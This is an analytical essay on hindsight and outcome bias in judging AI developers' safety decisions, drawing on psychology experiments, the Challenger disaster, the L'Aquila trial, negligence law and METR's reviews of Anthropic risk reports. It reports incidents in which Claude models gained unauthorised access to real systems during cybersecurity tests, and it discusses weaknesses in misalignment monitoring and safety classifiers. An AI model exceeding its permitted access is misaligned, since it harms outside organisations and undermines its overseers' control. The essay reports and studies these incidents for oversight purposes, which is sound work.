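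Hedden concedes that people may shift their estimates too far after learning an outcome. Fischhoff's third experiment allows a rough check. In it, knowing the outcome raised students' guesses about other students' answers by 8.7 percentage points. Everyone had read the same passage, so there was no hidden evidence to infer, and with four possible outcomes the average starting probability was 25%. A student who thought the passage was equally likely to support a probability of 15% or 35%, and who trusted the others to read it correctly, should move from 25% to 29% on learning that the outcome had happened. A move of 9 points would make sense only if the two possibilities were as far apart as 10% and 40%. Sound reasoning could therefore explain some of the rise, but it could explain all of it only if the students were very unsure what the passage supported.

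*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), a reply to Hedden, argues that psychologists have often designed their studies with these points in mind, and that ample evidence of both biases remains. The strongest example is Baron and Hershey's roulette experiment, in which participants had no hidden evidence to infer and no reason to doubt the odds, yet the outcome still changed their ratings. Sanchirico accepts that one of the experiments, apparently this one, had adequate controls, but suspects that participants may have called a decision "good" when they meant it had turned out well. That can't easily explain why the outcome still had an effect, though a smaller one, on people who had said it should not affect their ratings.

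Baron and Hershey argued that participants who disbelieved what the researchers told them about the decision-maker's knowledge would still be biased in their judgement unless they had a good reason for the disbelief. Reviewers of AI incidents often have a good reason, because the developer wrote most of the file and has a lot to lose. They can therefore let a bad outcome affect their judgement of the decision more than the participants could, but only as far as their doubts about the file justify.

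Sanchirico and Hedden both warn that trying to remove hindsight bias could make verdicts less accurate. Sanchirico worries that people may give outcomes too little weight as evidence, and that the bias would then offset this error. That is possible, but the bias would be the right size only by coincidence. It would also affect verdicts where the record was complete and the outcome should have counted for nothing. A reviewer can instead judge the file without the outcome first, and then state how much more probable the harm would have been if the developer had been careless in some way the file doesn't reveal.

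## How reviews become too lenient

Most careless decisions cause no harm, and people tend to take the lack of harm as a sign that the decision was sound. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or came close to failing and survived by chance. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure, although only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

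In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People who read about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, but they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. A review board could therefore become more willing to take a risk after a near miss without changing its recorded estimate of that risk.

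A near miss can be a reason to think the risk is higher. Suppose a developer tests AI agents in a sealed environment, and a reviewer considers failure rates of 1 in 1,000 runs and 1 in 100 runs equally likely. The seal fails once in the first 100 runs, and the agent that gets out reaches an empty server instead of a customer's database. That was lucky, but it has no bearing on how often the seal fails. One failure in 100 runs is about four times as probable at the higher rate, so the reviewer should now be about 80% confident in that rate. The reviewer's overall estimate of the failure rate should rise by half, from 0.55% of runs to 0.82%.

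The way people describe a near miss affects what they do next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. An incident report that begins with "no customer data was affected" encourages readers to see the incident as a disaster that did not occur.

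Professional reviewers also count quiet periods as evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. METR said its confidence rested partly on the model's having been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

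The lack of demonstrations is fairly good evidence that the model has no dramatic new ability, because one of its many users would probably have noticed one and shown it to others. The lack of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because even a dangerous model would probably operate for a few weeks without causing one. In the earlier example, a harmless release lowered the probability of carelessness only from 20% to about 19%.

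### How NASA came to accept a recurring fault

Tinsley later wrote that organisations often fail to learn from near misses, sometimes because of dysfunctional leadership but also for more basic psychological reasons. The best-known example of this failure is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

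Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. They worked out how much erosion a ring could survive and concluded that there was a safety margin, and the flights continued. When the damage recurred, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. On the night before Challenger's last flight, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it.

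Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of the fault the "normalization of deviance". In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, including those for accepting a known risk, rather than secretly breaking the rules to meet a schedule. An outside check of whether staff followed procedure, like the roughly annual one in Anthropic's policy, could therefore have passed launch after launch. A reviewer who looked at each launch separately could also have missed the problem, because each increase in accepted risk was small. To notice the drift, a reviewer has to compare the risk staff accept today with the risk they said they would accept before the first fault appeared.

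The account also gives reviewers reason not to be too harsh. Vaughan argues that the danger signs look clear to us because we know about the accident, and that the engineers at the time saw signals that were mixed, weak or routine. Vaughan also chose this case because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often organisations accept a recurring fault and come to no harm, or how often they are right to accept it.

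AI developers could drift in a similar way by moving the thresholds in their safety frameworks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects laboratories to modify a threshold if crossing it seems harmless. Anthropic updated its threshold for automating AI research before its August report. That doesn't prove drift, because early thresholds for a new technology are likely to need correcting. A reviewer can ask whether the reason for the change would have been convincing a year earlier, when no model was close to the old threshold.

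### Reviews that start only after harm

People are also less likely to review a decision that caused no harm. In the earlier example, developers made 20 careless decisions, each with a 5% chance of causing harm. If reviews start only after harm, reviewers will examine one of these 20 decisions on average. If the decisions are independent, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 causes harm, in which case reviewers will examine none of them. Even then, there is a 55% chance that at least one of the 80 careful decisions causes harm and leads to a review.

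Looking only at failures can also hide their cause. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that managers who discussed the effect of temperature had compared only the flights with damaged O-rings. Those flights took place in both warm and cold weather, so temperature didn't seem to matter. The undamaged flights made the pattern obvious:

| Temperature of the O-rings at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
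|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |

A reviewer who studies only AI releases that caused harm faces the same difficulty. If most of those releases followed rushed testing, rushing could be dangerous, or nearly every developer could be rushing. The reviewer can't tell which without also examining releases that caused no harm, which a regular sample of uneventful decisions would supply.

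Serious events can also go unnoticed for months when nobody complains of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, which happened in January. Staff found it only in August, while collecting material to share with METR.

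Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the absence of complaints, but it depends on the first scan detecting the signs of access and on a Claude model judging the conduct of other Claude models.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity blog, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. These classifiers are programs that screen for dangerous requests, in this case ones involving known types of chemical and biological weapons. Someone who knew only that no attack had followed could have believed throughout those months that the classifiers worked.

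### People who judge their own failures

Harm usually leads the company to review itself, but its staff then have the self-protective motive that Roese and Vohs described. Mark and Mellor (1991), in *Effect of self-relevance of an event on hindsight bias*, asked workers who had lost their jobs in a round of layoffs, workers who had kept theirs and other members of the community how foreseeable the layoffs had been. Those who had lost their jobs rated the layoffs the least foreseeable.

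This could be self-protection, because a worker who saw the layoffs coming would have to explain why they hadn't prepared. But the three groups also had different information and different reasons to pay attention before the layoffs. Some workers may have had good reason to think their jobs were safe.

Louie's (1999) experiment, *Decision makers' hindsight bias after receiving favorable and unfavorable outcome feedback*, avoids much of this problem because participants worked from the same case. They decided whether to buy a company's shares and then learned how the price had moved. They showed hindsight bias when their decision turned out well but not when it turned out badly. After a good outcome they could take credit for having known, but after a bad one they would have had to admit ignoring what they knew.

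People can also protect themselves by deciding that a failure was inevitable. *I Never Had a Chance* (Tykocinski, 2001) describes how people cope with a disappointment by lowering their estimate of how likely success was. An engineer whose model caused harm might likewise believe that attackers would have succeeded whatever the developer did. The same engineer could consistently believe that nobody could have predicted the attack, and each belief excuses the decision.

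These findings come from studies of jobs, shares and personal disappointments, so they don't show how strong the effect is inside an AI company. They do suggest that a company's conclusion that it could not have foreseen a harm needs support from records made at the time, not only from the people who made the decision.

### Giving the outcome too little weight

Reviewers with no interests of their own to protect can also be too lenient. In *Judging audit quality in light of adverse outcomes*, Peecher and Piercey (2008) examined how people judge auditors, the accountants who check a company's books, after something has gone wrong. Earlier studies had found that people thought negligence more likely once they knew about a bad outcome. Some increase is correct, as the section on evidence explained, so Peecher and Piercey compared people's judgements with the probability of negligence that Bayes'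 rule gives.

When that probability was below 40%, people judged the auditor too harshly. When it was higher, they gave the bad outcome too little weight and judged the auditor too leniently, an error called "reverse outcome bias". If this carries over to AI, the direction of the error will depend on how common carelessness is. In the earlier example, when 5% of all decisions were careless, harm raised the probability of carelessness to 21%, so reviewers would tend to be too harsh. When 20% were careless, harm raised it to 56%, so reviewers would tend to be too lenient.

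This doesn't prove that people become lenient because they fear hindsight bias. The same pattern would appear if people avoided extreme probabilities, guessing too high when the right answer was low and too low when it was high. Either way, a remedy for harshness can make some verdicts worse. A related paper, *Judging Auditor Negligence*, points out that accounting researchers had tried to improve judgements by reducing people's reliance on outcomes, because they assumed people rely on outcomes too much. The same treatment would increase the error of a reviewer who already relies on them too little.

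Reviewers who know about hindsight bias could also over-correct by subtracting a standard amount from their risk estimates. Suppose a reviewer of the hospital case concludes that the chance of serious damage was 12%, well above the 7.5% at which the release stopped making sense. Knowing the outcome raised estimates by an average of 10.8 percentage points in Fischhoff's first experiment, so the reviewer subtracts that amount, gets about 1% and clears the developer. If the first estimate was unbiased, the reviewer has excused a reckless release. The bias varies too much between tasks for any standard deduction to be safe.

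### "Nobody could have known"

After a new technology causes harm, its developer can easily claim, sometimes correctly, that nobody could have known. The claim may mean only that nobody did know, which investigators can often check through messages and interviews, or it may mean that no reasonable effort would have revealed the danger. To check the second meaning, they can give the original model to competent testers who haven't heard what happened, with the time and tools that the developer had. The claim looks doubtful if the testers find the weakness and more plausible if they don't, although another team might still have found it.

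The claim is harder to check if the developer never wrote down what it expected. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't usually make structured, standard claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control.

METR found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 contained few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, and that its main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of employees. Anthropic also did not say, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals. If such goals later came to light, the company could call them a surprise, while a critic could call the misbehaviour already on record a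 warning. If Anthropic had predicted that the model would fail at certain tasks, both sides could have checked the prediction within weeks, without waiting for harm.

#### Two reviews without a disaster

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how outsiders can judge a company's reasoning when no catastrophe has occurred. The October review covered the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe, and the November review covered the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

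| | October review | November review |
|---|---|---|
| **What METR could see** | Only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data |
| **Anthropic's control over publication** | It could veto the review or redact any part | It could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether findings depended on the redacted material |
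| **What Anthropic changed** | It made no redactions. METR made minor changes after its comments, and no conclusion changed | It made redactions, and METR described those that were important to its conclusions |
| **METR's conclusion** | The risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

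In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company's conclusion but accepted little of its argument. Their best guess was that the risk was low because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

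If a year passes without a catastrophe, a reviewer who judges by results may credit the safeguards. In METR's view, much of the credit would belong to the models' limits, which new models may not have. A reviewer's agreement with a company's conclusion is therefore of little use in judging its next decision unless the reviewer also explains which of the company's reasons were sound.

The threshold in the November review concerns how much AI is speeding up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's previous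 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less certain. That version's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it left out the possibility that the speed-up exceeded two, which was the most important uncertainty because the threshold was set at two.

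METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold at the time. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, so it could use evidence that did not exist when Anthropic wrote its report. A review can therefore involve hindsight even when no disaster has occurred. But the sentence in the private report does not depend on hindsight, because it shows that Anthropic itself considered the crossing plausible in August.

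It is still uncertain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Brinsa reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate 1.3 times or three times the earlier one would not have surprised them. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

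Outsiders can't fully check either view. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but it did not request or receive access to try those models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

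The October review was easier for readers to check because Anthropic redacted nothing from it, but METR had seen much less. The November review rested on far better evidence, most of which the public can't see. Readers of either review have to rely partly on METR's judgement to decide whether METR was too lenient. The November review still revealed the difference between Anthropic's public and private wording, which reviewers might never have examined if they had waited for harm.

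## Legal tests that judge a decision by what was known when it was made

METR's November review could draw on evidence that appeared after Anthropic had finished its report. Courts are supposed to judge negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, without that advantage. Kamin and Rachlinski explain that to win a negligence case in the United States, the injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage. Damage and causation depend on what happened later, but breach depends on what the defendant knew, or should have known, before the injury.

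A defendant has to guard only against risks that a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a developer whose model helped criminals attack a hospital couldn't avoid liability just because it had expected them to attack banks.

These rules matter for AI because few others apply yet. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects American tort law to govern the development of the most advanced models until stronger regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, partly because it accounts more fully than rival rules for the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

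### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known account of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with no attendant aboard. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. A defendant who did not take the precaution is negligent if:

**B < P × L**

Suppose a developer could delay a release to repair its safeguards. The delay would cost $20 million, including the benefits users would lose by waiting, and would remove a 1% risk of a $1 billion loss. P × L is $10 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so releasing the model without the delay isn't negligent. The developer releases it, and the loss occurs. If hindsight leads a reviewer to put the risk at 4%, P × L becomes $40 million and the same decision looks negligent.

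The verdict changes at 2%, where the two sides are equal. The doubling of the odds that Fischhoff found would raise a 1% estimate to almost exactly 2%.

Hindsight can also distort the other two quantities. Suppose the developer had reasonably expected a loss of about $1 billion if anything went wrong, and the actual loss is $3 billion. A reviewer who keeps the original 1% probability but uses the actual loss gets an expected loss of $30 million, and finds negligence. Reviewers can also underestimate the burden, because they now know which weakness the staff should have spent the delay repairing.

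Few developers could defend a precise figure for P, but a reviewer can still calculate the break-even probability, here 2%, and consider whether the evidence in the file supports a higher or lower figure. Estimating the risk before doing that calculation is safer, because some jurors in the drawbridge experiment may have picked a number to suit their verdict.

### How other fields word the rule

American courts judge police force by what a reasonable officer would have done at the scene. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), as FindLaw recounts, a diabetic man hurried into a shop for orange juice, saw a long queue and hurried out, which made a police officer suspicious. Officers injured him while detaining him, though he had committed no crime. The US Supreme Court ruled that judges must not assess such force with "the 20/20 vision of hindsight". According to a training text from FLETC, which trains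 US federal police, the test is whether a reasonable officer could have thought the force justified, and the officer's own beliefs, good or bad, are irrelevant. By the same standard, a developer's sincere belief that its model was safe would not be a defence if no competent developer could have shared it.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the US Supreme Court ruled that courts judging a police officer's use of force must use the facts "as then known to the officer", but may consider relevant events from any earlier time. An officer near Houston had stopped a driver over suspected toll violations. When the car began to move, the officer jumped onto its doorsill and, two seconds later, shot and killed the driver. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when the officer could reasonably have feared for his life, and ruled in his favour. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that limit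 and sent the case back. Earlier events can help either side. In a previous case, a five-minute car chase had helped to justify shots that officers fired when the car had almost stopped.

The Court left open whether officers' role in creating the danger counts against them. People reviewing AI developers' decisions will often face the same question. A developer may decide sensibly whether to shut down a model under attack, but have only an hour to decide because it never set up monitoring. A reviewer can avoid the difficulty by treating the earlier choice about monitoring as a separate risk decision and judging it by what the developer knew when it made that choice.

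The test for defence lawyers addresses missing information more directly. In *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), a lawyer whose client had admitted three murders did not seek a psychiatric report or look for further character witnesses before sentencing, and the judge imposed the death penalty. The Supreme Court found the lawyer's choice reasonable, partly because it kept damaging evidence about the client out of the hearing. The Court told judges to make every effort to remove the effects of hindsight. It also ruled that choices made after a thorough investigation are almost beyond challenge, while choices made after a partial one are reasonable only so far as professional judgement supports the decision to stop investigating.

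A prisoner who makes such a claim must also show a reasonable probability that better work would have changed the result. Courts may consider that question first and reject the claim without deciding whether the lawyer performed badly. This saves time, but an AI review that copied the approach would let careless testing go unexamined whenever it made no difference to the result.

A similar rule applies to trustees, who manage money for other people. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most American states have adopted, requires courts to judge a trustee's decision by the circumstances at the time "and not by hindsight". Courts must also consider each investment as part of the whole portfolio, so a risky holding can be prudent if others balance it. The portfolio rule is a poor fit for AI, because a developer's harmless releases do not help the people injured by another release.

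The duty to keep monitoring applies better to AI developers. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), the Supreme Court held that trustees must continue to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones. Similarly, a developer that released a model on good evidence makes a new decision each time it learns something important and leaves the model running.

Utility regulators use a prudence test to decide which costs customers should bear. Under the prudent-investment rule, an electricity company can recover what it sensibly spent on a power plant, even if the plant later proves unnecessary. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), a group of companies had planned seven nuclear units in 1967. They cancelled four of them in 1980, after the oil crisis and the Three Mile Island accident had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. Pennsylvania's regulator found that the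 companies had acted prudently at every stage until the cancellation. But a state law barred Duquesne from charging customers for the roughly $35 million it had spent on the abandoned plants, because those plants had never served them, and the Supreme Court upheld that result.

The regulator had found no fault, but the company still bore the loss. Similarly, an AI developer could owe compensation for harm caused by a sound decision.

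All these tests let courts examine the decision itself more closely than the business judgment rule usually allows for company directors. But the outcome may still influence judges who apply them, since instructions to ignore outcomes have often failed in experiments.

### The L'Aquila earthquake trial

On 31 March 2009, scientists and officials met in the Italian city of L'Aquila to assess the earthquake risk after months of small tremors in the area. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and a government official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence to two years. The supreme court upheld both results in 2015 (Cartlidge, 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*).

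The charge against the six experts was that their risk assessment had been "approximate, generic and ineffective", and that they had given the public incomplete and contradictory information. But many scientists thought the court had convicted them for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In his written reasons, the Tribunale di L'Aquila's *Motivazione* (2012), Judge Marco Billi denied that he was judging with hindsight (*senno del poi*). He did not claim that a better analysis would have predicted the earthquake, or that the experts should have evacuated the city.

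Some of his criticisms would have been just as valid if no earthquake had followed. At the meeting, one expert recalled that smaller shocks had come before some recent earthquakes, while another mentioned only swarms that no large earthquake had followed. Nobody resolved the difference. The chairman concluded that there was no reason to treat a series of small shocks as a precursor of a large one. Yet a report presented at the same meeting linked the city's great earthquakes of 1461 and 1703 to sequences that sometimes included warning shocks.

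The appeal judges also judged the experts by the position before the earthquake, but they disagreed about what the experts had to do. Imperiale and Vanclay (2019), in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, compare the two rulings:

| Question | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the experts owe? | A complete assessment of everything that affected the risk | A scientifically correct analysis of the tremors, since no regulation defined a proper risk assessment |
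| Did they have to consider weak buildings and where people lived? | Yes | No, because this was irrelevant to the purpose of the meeting |
| Who was responsible for what the public heard? | All seven defendants, who should have corrected misleading statements | The civil protection department and De Bernardinis |

Judging the decision by what was known at the time therefore didn't settle the verdict. A review of an AI developer could have the same problem if nobody had established beforehand what an adequate assessment must contain.

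The courts also had to establish what scientists knew in March 2009. *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (Cartlidge, 2015) reports that the appeal judges thought scientists did not begin to take seriously the idea that small earthquakes trigger larger ones until after L'Aquila. The seismologist Francesco Mulargia called it "scientifically false" that a cluster of tremors leaves the probability of a large earthquake unchanged, though he agreed that 99 swarms in 100 lead to nothing. Judge Billi had cited a book co-written by one of the defendants, Mauro Dolce, that put unusual seismic activity first among the proposed warning signs. That weakens the claim that the idea was new, but doesn't establish that the warning sign was reliable.

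Dolce later defended the acquittals in a paper with Di Bucci and Savadori, *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk* (2019). They attribute the conviction partly to hindsight bias and quote expert evidence that 23 swarms had affected the region in the 20th century, eight of them near L'Aquila, without a strong earthquake following. This evidence is useful because it includes the cases where nothing happened. But they are wrong to claim that assessing the specific risk at that moment would have been the same as predicting the earthquake, because an expert can say that a risk has risen but is still low without saying that the event will happen.

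Whether a low risk calls for a precaution depends on how burdensome the precaution is. The Italian courts didn't use the Hand formula, but it helps to explain why the official's position was worse than the scientists'. Evacuating a city of about 70,000 people would have been extremely expensive and hard to justify at such a low probability, but it would have been almost no burden to refrain from telling people that they were safe. De Bernardinis told a television interviewer that, according to scientists, there was "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy. The prosecution argued that 29 of the victims would have gone outside if such reassurance hadn't kept them indoors. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the appeal court held him responsible for 13 of those deaths.

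The official had recorded the interview a few hours before the experts met. Even a reviewer who knew nothing about the earthquake could have objected that he announced the result of an assessment before it took place. *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain* (Shore, 2012) also blames the scientists, because they could have corrected the public message and did not. The appeal court disagreed because it found no proof that the scientists knew of any plan for a public statement.

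Hindsight can also affect the written record. Imperiale and Vanclay date the draft minutes to 2 April and the formal minutes to 6 April, the day of the earthquake, which struck at 3:32 in the morning. Nobody at the trial questioned the formal minutes, and someone who attended the meeting confirmed them. The draft is still safer evidence because its writer couldn't have known about the earthquake. In the draft, one expert says he would rule out the swarm being the prelude to a larger event. His remark is milder in the formal minutes, where he says that merely observing many small earthquakes does not amount to a warning sign. A reviewer of an AI incident should check when staff last edited each document, since the date on the first page may not reflect later changes.

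### Whose knowledge counts

In a company, "known at the time" can mean known to the people who made the decision, known to someone in the company, or discoverable by testing. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer writes a memo about a weakness in a model's safeguards, and the memo never reaches the executives who approve the release. The executives didn't know about the weakness, but the company had the information. If the engineer had never looked, nobody would have known, although a test might have revealed it.

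Blame for an individual decision-maker should start with what that person knew. That is a poor test for the company, because it would reward executives who discourage bad news. An executive who never saw a warning memo may still be at fault for running a company where such memos stop at team leaders.

Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their duties. Some also combine what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting rules, "the bank knows them all", and the appeal court accepted this. Other courts have refused to combine employees' knowledge to prove fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. In a review of whether a company took enough care, combining that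 knowledge seems fair if the company could reasonably have brought it together before it decided.

Hindsight can also distort judgments made this way. For example, staff might have written 400 warnings in the year before a ransomware attack and had time to investigate 40. An investigator who searches the files for "ransomware" will find the one that came true, and it will look decisive. To judge whether the company should have acted on it, the investigator has to compare it with the other 399. Ignoring it was a failure if it was among the 40 most serious and best supported, but if it ranked 200th, investigating it would have meant neglecting a stronger warning.

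Companies also store information that nobody has read. Anthropic had transcripts of a serious incident from January that its staff noticed only in August. The company could have found out about the incident in February by searching its own files, but it would be odd to say that it knew then. How much that counts against a company depends on how much effort the search would have taken and whether the company had a reason to search. If a monitoring program had flagged the transcripts and nobody had read the alert, the case against the company would be much stronger.

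Information that a company could have discovered by testing is the hardest to judge. Learned Hand dealt with a similar problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Hand held the tugs' owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. An AI developer therefore can't fully excuse skipping a test by showing that its competitors skipped it too.

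The Hand formula can also show when a developer should run a test. In the example of the $20 million delay, suppose the developer's 1% estimate combines two possibilities. There is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden weakness, which would make the $1 billion loss 10% likely, and a 90% chance that it has no weakness and is safe. If the developer can't tell which is true, releasing the model without delay is still right, because the expected loss of $10 million is less than the cost of the delay. But if a test would reveal the weakness, then one time in ten the developer would find it and delay, spending $20 million to avoid an expected loss of $100 million. That saves $80 million, so the test is worth 10% of $80 million, or $8 million. A developer that refused to spend $1 million on the test was careless, even though its release was reasonable given the little it knew.

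After the harm, a reviewer knows which test would have found the weakness. Before the release, the same 10% chance might have been spread evenly over 20 possible weaknesses, each needing its own $1 million test. Each test would then have had a 0.5% chance of finding something and been worth $400,000, so the developer would not have had a duty to run any of them. A reviewer who criticises a missing test should therefore identify what pointed to that test rather than the others before the release.

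Holding a company responsible for risks it should have discovered reduces its incentive to stay ignorant but doesn't remove it, because it is easier to find a memo showing what the company knew than to prove it should have run a test nobody proposed. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is especially troubling because society depends on them to find those risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve this, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check that developers are looking for risks before any harm occurs.

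## Legal rules that withhold the outcome, defer to the decision-maker or drop the question of fault

Tests such as the Hand formula require judges and jurors to set aside what they know about the outcome, and experiments suggest that many of them can't. Jeffrey Rachlinski, the law professor who helped run the drawbridge experiment, argues that courts sensed this long ago and developed rules that don't depend on anyone ignoring a known outcome. He first argued this in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (1998) and restated it in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts* (2000).

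According to Rachlinski, no known method lets people who know an outcome recover the judgement they would have made without it. A few methods help somewhat, such as having people explain in detail how other outcomes could have happened, but he considers them too foreign to a trial for courts to use. Courts could easily demand stronger proof from the injured person, but this could correct for the bias too little or too much. They have instead excluded information that nobody could have had beforehand, or compared the defendant's conduct with a standard that already existed. Civil engineers, who can't calculate exactly how much support a building needs, cope with error in a similar way by multiplying their estimate by a safety factor of three to eight.

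Rachlinski finds that courts have adapted to hindsight bias mostly in the kinds of cases that juries decide. He attributes this to people noticing a bias more easily in others than in themselves, so judges guard against jurors' hindsight bias and overlook their own. An AI company that designs the review of its own decisions may also overlook its own bias.

In 2000 he could say that every published test had reproduced hindsight bias, but a test in Brazil has since failed to do so. In experiments that he later helped to run, judges ruled evenly on police searches, which also casts doubt on the claim that nobody can judge fairly in hindsight. But their rulings support the other half of his argument, because the judges had detailed rules to apply.

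*Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) warns lawmakers against rushing from this research to reforms that favour defendants. Hindsight bias is only one of several distortions in a lawsuit, and others help the defendant. Jurors tend to distrust the motives of people who sue, and injured people face obstacles in getting a claim to court. If one distortion makes jurors too harsh and another makes them too lenient by the same amount, removing only the first makes verdicts worse. Peters adds that real jurors deliberate together, and that they have more at stake and hear fuller evidence than participants in experiments.

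Nobody has measured whether these distortions cancel out. Even if they do on average, they will rarely cancel exactly in any one case. Several of the obstacles Peters lists also don't exist in a review outside court, where nobody has to find a lawyer or persuade a suspicious jury. Rachlinski concedes that courts may overreact to hindsight bias, and that it could become an excuse for dismissing claims by people whom judges already dislike.

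### Keeping evidence from the people who judge

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars injured people from using later safety measures to prove negligence or a defect. If a developer adds a filter the day after an attack, for example, the filter cannot be used to prove that the developer was negligent in not having it all along. The rule also encourages repairs, since a company might put them off if it expects jurors to treat every repair as an admission of fault. A judge can still admit the fix for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was possible if the defendant denies it.

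Rachlinski notes that the rule keeps a little relevant evidence from jurors. In a review of fault, that is probably a small loss. A fix that took one afternoon seems to prove that the precaution was easy, but it may have been easy only because staff had learned from the attack where to look. A bigger limitation is that jurors still hear about the accident.

Courts occasionally withhold a more central fact from juries. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), which Wittlin discusses, a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat, and a search found no weapon. Most of the appeal judges thought the jury should not hear that the man was unarmed, because the officer hadn't known it. The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide what kind of movement the man had made and whether to believe the officer.

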